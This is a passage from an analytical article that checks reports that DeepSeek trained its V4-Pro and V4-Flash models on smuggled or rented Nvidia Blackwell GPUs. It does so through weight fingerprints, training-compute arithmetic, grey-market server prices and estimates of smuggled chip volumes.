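V4-Flash's pattern is consistent with a cluster of B200s, one of the two GPU types PhoneArena named, but also with a cluster of B300s. Nearly every eight-GPU Blackwell server contains one or the other, so the match would be expected of almost any developer with such servers and adds little to PhoneArena's credibility. The pattern does not support the claim that DeepSeek used B100s, since Unemployment Labs attributes the 148-SM pattern to the B200 and B300.

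V4-Pro's layout suggests a GB200 or GB300, neither of which PhoneArena mentioned. A B200 does not have enough SMs to produce that layout under PyTorch's ordinary settings. The GB200 and GB300 go mainly into rack-scale systems, whereas The Decoder's summary of The Information's article said that the smugglers used eight-chip servers. This mismatch is a problem for the December accounts because V4-Pro is the larger model and the better candidate for the "next major model" they described.

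There are several ways to reconcile them:

- DeepSeek may have had two groups of Blackwells, and The Information's sources knew about only one. The two patterns already imply that DeepSeek had access to at least two types of system, so this requires the fewest extra assumptions.
- The sources may have been right about Blackwells in general, with the reference to B200s and B100s being PhoneArena's mistake. The detail about eight-chip servers would then also have to be wrong, or apply only to some of the chips.
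- DeepSeek may have created V4-Pro's starting weights on a few GB200s and trained the model on B200s. This is possible, but there is no obvious reason to do it.
- DeepSeek may have acquired or rented the GB200s or GB300s after the sources spoke. V4 came out more than four months after the article, which leaves time for a change of hardware, though a training run of two or three months would have had to start soon afterwards.

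PhoneArena's description of a single stock of B200s and B100s is therefore incomplete at best. If DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on the same chips that created its weights, the company's most important cluster contained no B200s or B100s.

### Renting Blackwells abroad

A B200 in Malaysia produces exactly the same numbers as one in Inner Mongolia. As DePue himself says, the weights contain no information about where a chip was, who owned it or how its owner obtained it. Chinese companies could generally rent Blackwells abroad lawfully at the time, so the study alone does not show that anyone broke US export law.

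Rental is a realistic explanation because plenty of suitable hardware is near China. Owen cites an Epoch AI estimate that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025. PhoneArena's upper figure of 2,300 is less than 1% of that. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwells were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to use. According to China Money Network, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that Chinese companies were still training models on the latest Nvidia chips and named smuggling and overseas data centres as possible sources.

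The 152-SM pattern in V4-Pro makes it somewhat more likely that DeepSeek rented the hardware for that model. A foreign cloud company can install the heavy, liquid-cooled GB200 and GB300 cabinets openly and get Nvidia's help to run them, while a smuggler has to move and rebuild them in secret. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has the same pattern, and the US government says Moonshot's chips are in Thailand, not China.

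But this only modestly favours rental. The Shanghai loan documents suggest that at least one GB300 cabinet reached China, and if one did, others could have too. Rental would also mean that The Information's sources and the US official were all wrong about the location or were describing different chips from those used to create V4.

Both explanations could be true. DeepSeek could have started training V4-Flash on smuggled B200s in China and V4-Pro on rented cabinets in Southeast Asia, which would fit both fingerprints and most of what the anonymous sources said. No source has reported such a split, and DeepSeek could equally have rented all the chips or obtained all of them from smugglers.

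## Whether 2,000 to 2,300 chips is a plausible number

V4's weights contain traces of the type of chip that trained the model, but nobody can tell from them how many chips were used. Anyone can check PhoneArena's number with arithmetic, though, because the computing needed to train a model depends mainly on its size and the amount of text it is trained on, and DeepSeek published both.

### Could that many chips train V4-Pro?

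The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and the active ones are those the model uses for any one token. Each takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

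6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

A B200 has a dense speed of 4.5 petaFLOPS at 8 bits and 2.25 at 16 bits, but no cluster runs at full speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Unemployment Labs assumed that they reach 35% of it, which is called the utilisation. At that rate 2,000 B200s perform about 3.15 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations a second and would finish in 3.08 million seconds, or 36 days. The same calculation for the other cases gives these training times in days:

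| Chip | 2,000 chips, 8-bit | 2,300 chips, 8-bit | 2,000 chips, 16-bit | 2,300 chips, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B100 | 46 | 40 | 92 | 80 |
| B200 | 36 | 31 | 71 | 62 |
| GB200 | 32 | 28 | 64 | 56 |

The 16-bit columns are more realistic, even though DeepSeek probably did much of V4's training at 8 bits, as it had with V3. V3 is a useful check because its training time is known. According to the summary in *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), it had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.788 million H800-hours. By the same formula, its training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 327 trillion a second for each chip. An H800's dense speed is about 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits. DeepSeek therefore got 33% of the 16-bit speed, close to the 35% that Unemployment Labs assumed, but only 17%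 of the 8-bit speed. If it did about as well on Blackwells, 2,000 to 2,300 B200s would have needed a little over two months.

The formula also ignores the attention calculations, in which the model relates tokens to one another. These grow with the length of the text, and DeepSeek lengthened its training sequences in stages from about 4,000 tokens to a million. DeepSeek also reported "notable instability challenges", including sudden jumps in the model's error. It switched on one of its remedies only after such a jump, and training was about 20% slower while that remedy was on. Even if the whole run had been 20% slower, 2,000 B200s would have finished it in 86 days.

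DeepSeek would have had enough time for such a run. If it had started on 10 December 2025, the day The Information published its story, with 2,000 B200s and a 71-day run, it would have finished pre-training V4-Pro around 19 February, nine weeks before the release. Training V4-Flash on the same chips afterwards would have taken another 18 days. DeepSeek probably had more time than this, because the six sources described work that was already under way.

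DeepSeek did not strictly need Blackwells, however. V4-Pro needed about three times as much computing as V3, so the 2,048 H800s that trained V3 in 57 days could have trained V4-Pro in about 168 days. DeepSeek had 16 months between the two releases, so the arithmetic alone doesn't show that it used new chips.

### The study's estimates

Unemployment Labs used the same formula to estimate the number of Blackwells behind each model:

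| Model | Best estimate | Range | Assumed length of run | Matching chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | 2,000 to 2,500 | 750 to 6,000 | two to three months | GB200 or GB300 |
| V4-Flash | 1,000 to 1,500 | 250 to 4,500 | six to eight weeks | B200 or B300 |

PhoneArena's range of 2,000 to 2,300 chips falls within the best estimate for V4-Pro, but V4-Pro's weights match neither of the chips PhoneArena named. V4-Flash could have started on B200s, but its best estimate is well below 2,000 chips. The wider range for V4-Flash includes 2,000 to 2,300, since a cluster of that size would simply have finished sooner, in 16 to 18 days at the 16-bit speed.

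The ranges are so wide because the published information fixes the amount of computing but not the number of chips, and fewer chips can do the same work over a longer time. At the 16-bit speed, 1,000 B200s would need about 143 days to train V4-Pro, and 5,000 would need about 29. Unemployment Labs had to assume the length of the run, and that assumption determines its chip count.

The study's best estimates are also higher than the bare formula gives. For V4-Pro, the formula gives about 1,400 to 2,100 GB200s, running for two to three months at the 16-bit speed. DePue probably allowed for some of the work that the formula omits. His method gave 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, and DeepSeek had disclosed 2,048. This is some evidence that the method works, but it comes from only one model, trained on an older generation of chips.

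### Servers and their price

At eight GPUs per server, the alleged cluster would have 250 to 288 servers. If each drew the maximum power of Nvidia's DGX B200, the cluster would need 3.6 to 4.1 megawatts before cooling, a modest load for a data centre.

Lee and Li reported in *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* that an eight-B200 server cost 3 million to 3.5 million yuan in China in July 2025, or about $420,000 to $490,000. They called this a 50% markup. At those prices, the cluster would have cost $105 million to $141 million, roughly twice the estimated price of the H800s that trained V3. This total excludes the building and the network linking the servers.

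The Chinese market could have supplied such an order, though DeepSeek would have been a very large customer. One distributor, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold several hundred of these servers for nearly $400 million, and DeepSeek's 250 to 288 would have been between a quarter and about a third of that company's sales. Its chips would also have been about 15% to 17% of the roughly 13,000 B200s that smugglers sold in China between April and July 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures.

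Prices have risen sharply since then, though the later reports are about servers with the newer B300. By April 2026 one cost about 7 million yuan ($1 million), nearly double the earlier price, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidias B300 server at US1 million in China*. Its industry sources attributed the rise to a crackdown on smuggling and strong demand from Chinese technology companies. Sellers in Shenzhen were asking more than 15 million yuan in September and more than 17 million on 10 October, according to 财经杂志's *倒卖B300* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing. In November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported a black-market price of $2.8 million. Later that month, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) put it at up to $3.4 million, five to six times the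 US price.

| Date | Server | Price in China | Cost of 250 to 288 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Eight B200s | $420,000 to $490,000 | $105 million to $141 million |
| April 2026 | B300 | about $1 million | $250 million to $288 million |
| October 2026 | B300 | over $2.4 million | over $600 million to $700 million |
| Late November 2026 | B300 | up to $3.4 million | up to $850 million to $979 million |

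Some of these are asking prices that buyers may never have paid. Caijing followed a broker who spent two months looking for B300 servers without completing a sale. One night he waited outside a Shenzhen hotel where an owner of such servers was said to be staying, and found 40 or 50 people there, all middlemen like him.

The July 2025 prices are the most relevant to the allegation, because DeepSeek must have had its chips by December 2025. B300 servers cost only a little over $500,000 before their price nearly doubled, so a buyer in late 2025 probably paid close to the July range for B200s. The cost is therefore no reason to doubt PhoneArena's figure. The same number of smuggled servers might have cost almost a billion dollars in November 2026.

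### The share of all smuggled computing power

Epoch AI bases its H100-equivalents on dense 8-bit speed and appears to count one B200 as about 2.5 H100s. Its table of cases lists the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites, 80% of them B200s, as about 111,000 H100-equivalents, and the entry for the Supermicro case gives the same ratio.

On that basis, 2,000 to 2,300 B200s equal about 5,050 to 5,800 H100s, or 0.8% to 0.9% of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for all smuggled chips. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000, DeepSeek's share would be about 2%. Using the B200's listed dense speed of 4.5 petaFLOPS instead gives 4,500 to 5,200 H100-equivalents, which changes the share little.

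A share this small means the supply of smuggled chips did not limit DeepSeek to 2,300. Even a cluster of 5,000 B200s would have been less than 2% of the median estimate.

### What agreement in size can show

The calculations show that PhoneArena's figure is possible. They would count strongly against a claim that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 50 Blackwells, which would have taken almost eight years. But they do little to distinguish 2,000 chips from 1,000 or 5,000, so they don't confirm the figure.

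A training run can also use far fewer chips than a company owns. The study's estimates cover only the final run for each model. DeepSeek also needed chips for experiments and post-training, and it needs more to serve its users. In post-training, it trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then combined their abilities in one model. DePue thinks the four Chinese developers with Blackwell matches have probably spent billions of dollars in total on export-controlled GPUs. At his figure of $70,000 per GPU, each billion would buy about 14,000 GPUs.

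#### Whether "several thousand" means more

The study's estimates give some reason to think that The Information's wording, "several thousand", was accurate. V4-Flash and V4-Pro match different groups of chips, so DeepSeek may well have trained them on separate clusters. If it had both clusters at once, the study's best estimates add up to 3,000 to 4,000 Blackwells. "Several thousand" usually suggests at least 3,000, so the total fits that wording better than it fits PhoneArena's range. This comparison also assumes that the six sources had both clusters in mind, and DeepSeek could have rented one of them abroad.

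PhoneArena's range could still be right for one of the clusters, but as a count of all DeepSeek's Blackwells it is probably too low.

#### Whether the B100 weakens the figure

A cluster of only B100s could have trained V4-Pro in about three months at the 16-bit speed, and a mix of B100s and B200s would have been faster. The problem with the report's claim about B100s is that Nvidia probably never sold them in large numbers.

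The mistake about the B100 makes the figure of 2,000 to 2,300 chips slightly less credible. PhoneArena presented both the chip models and the range as details from The Information's report, so it is somewhat more likely that they came from the same source, in which case an error in one is a reason to distrust the other. If PhoneArena's writer instead added the models from general knowledge of the Blackwell family, the mistake has no bearing on the number.

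#### The resemblance to V3's cluster

The idea that PhoneArena's range came from a mix-up with V3's 2,048 H800s is conjecture. DeepSeek could easily have built clusters of similar size for the two models, which would also explain the resemblance. V4-Pro needed about three times as much computing as V3, and a B200 is a little more than twice as fast as an H800. At the same efficiency, about 2,650 B200s would have trained V4-Pro in the 57 days that V3 took.

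The figure's plausibility is weak evidence that it is true. By the same calculation, V3's cluster happened to be about the right size for V4-Pro on newer chips, so a writer who had copied V3's number by mistake would have produced an equally plausible figure.
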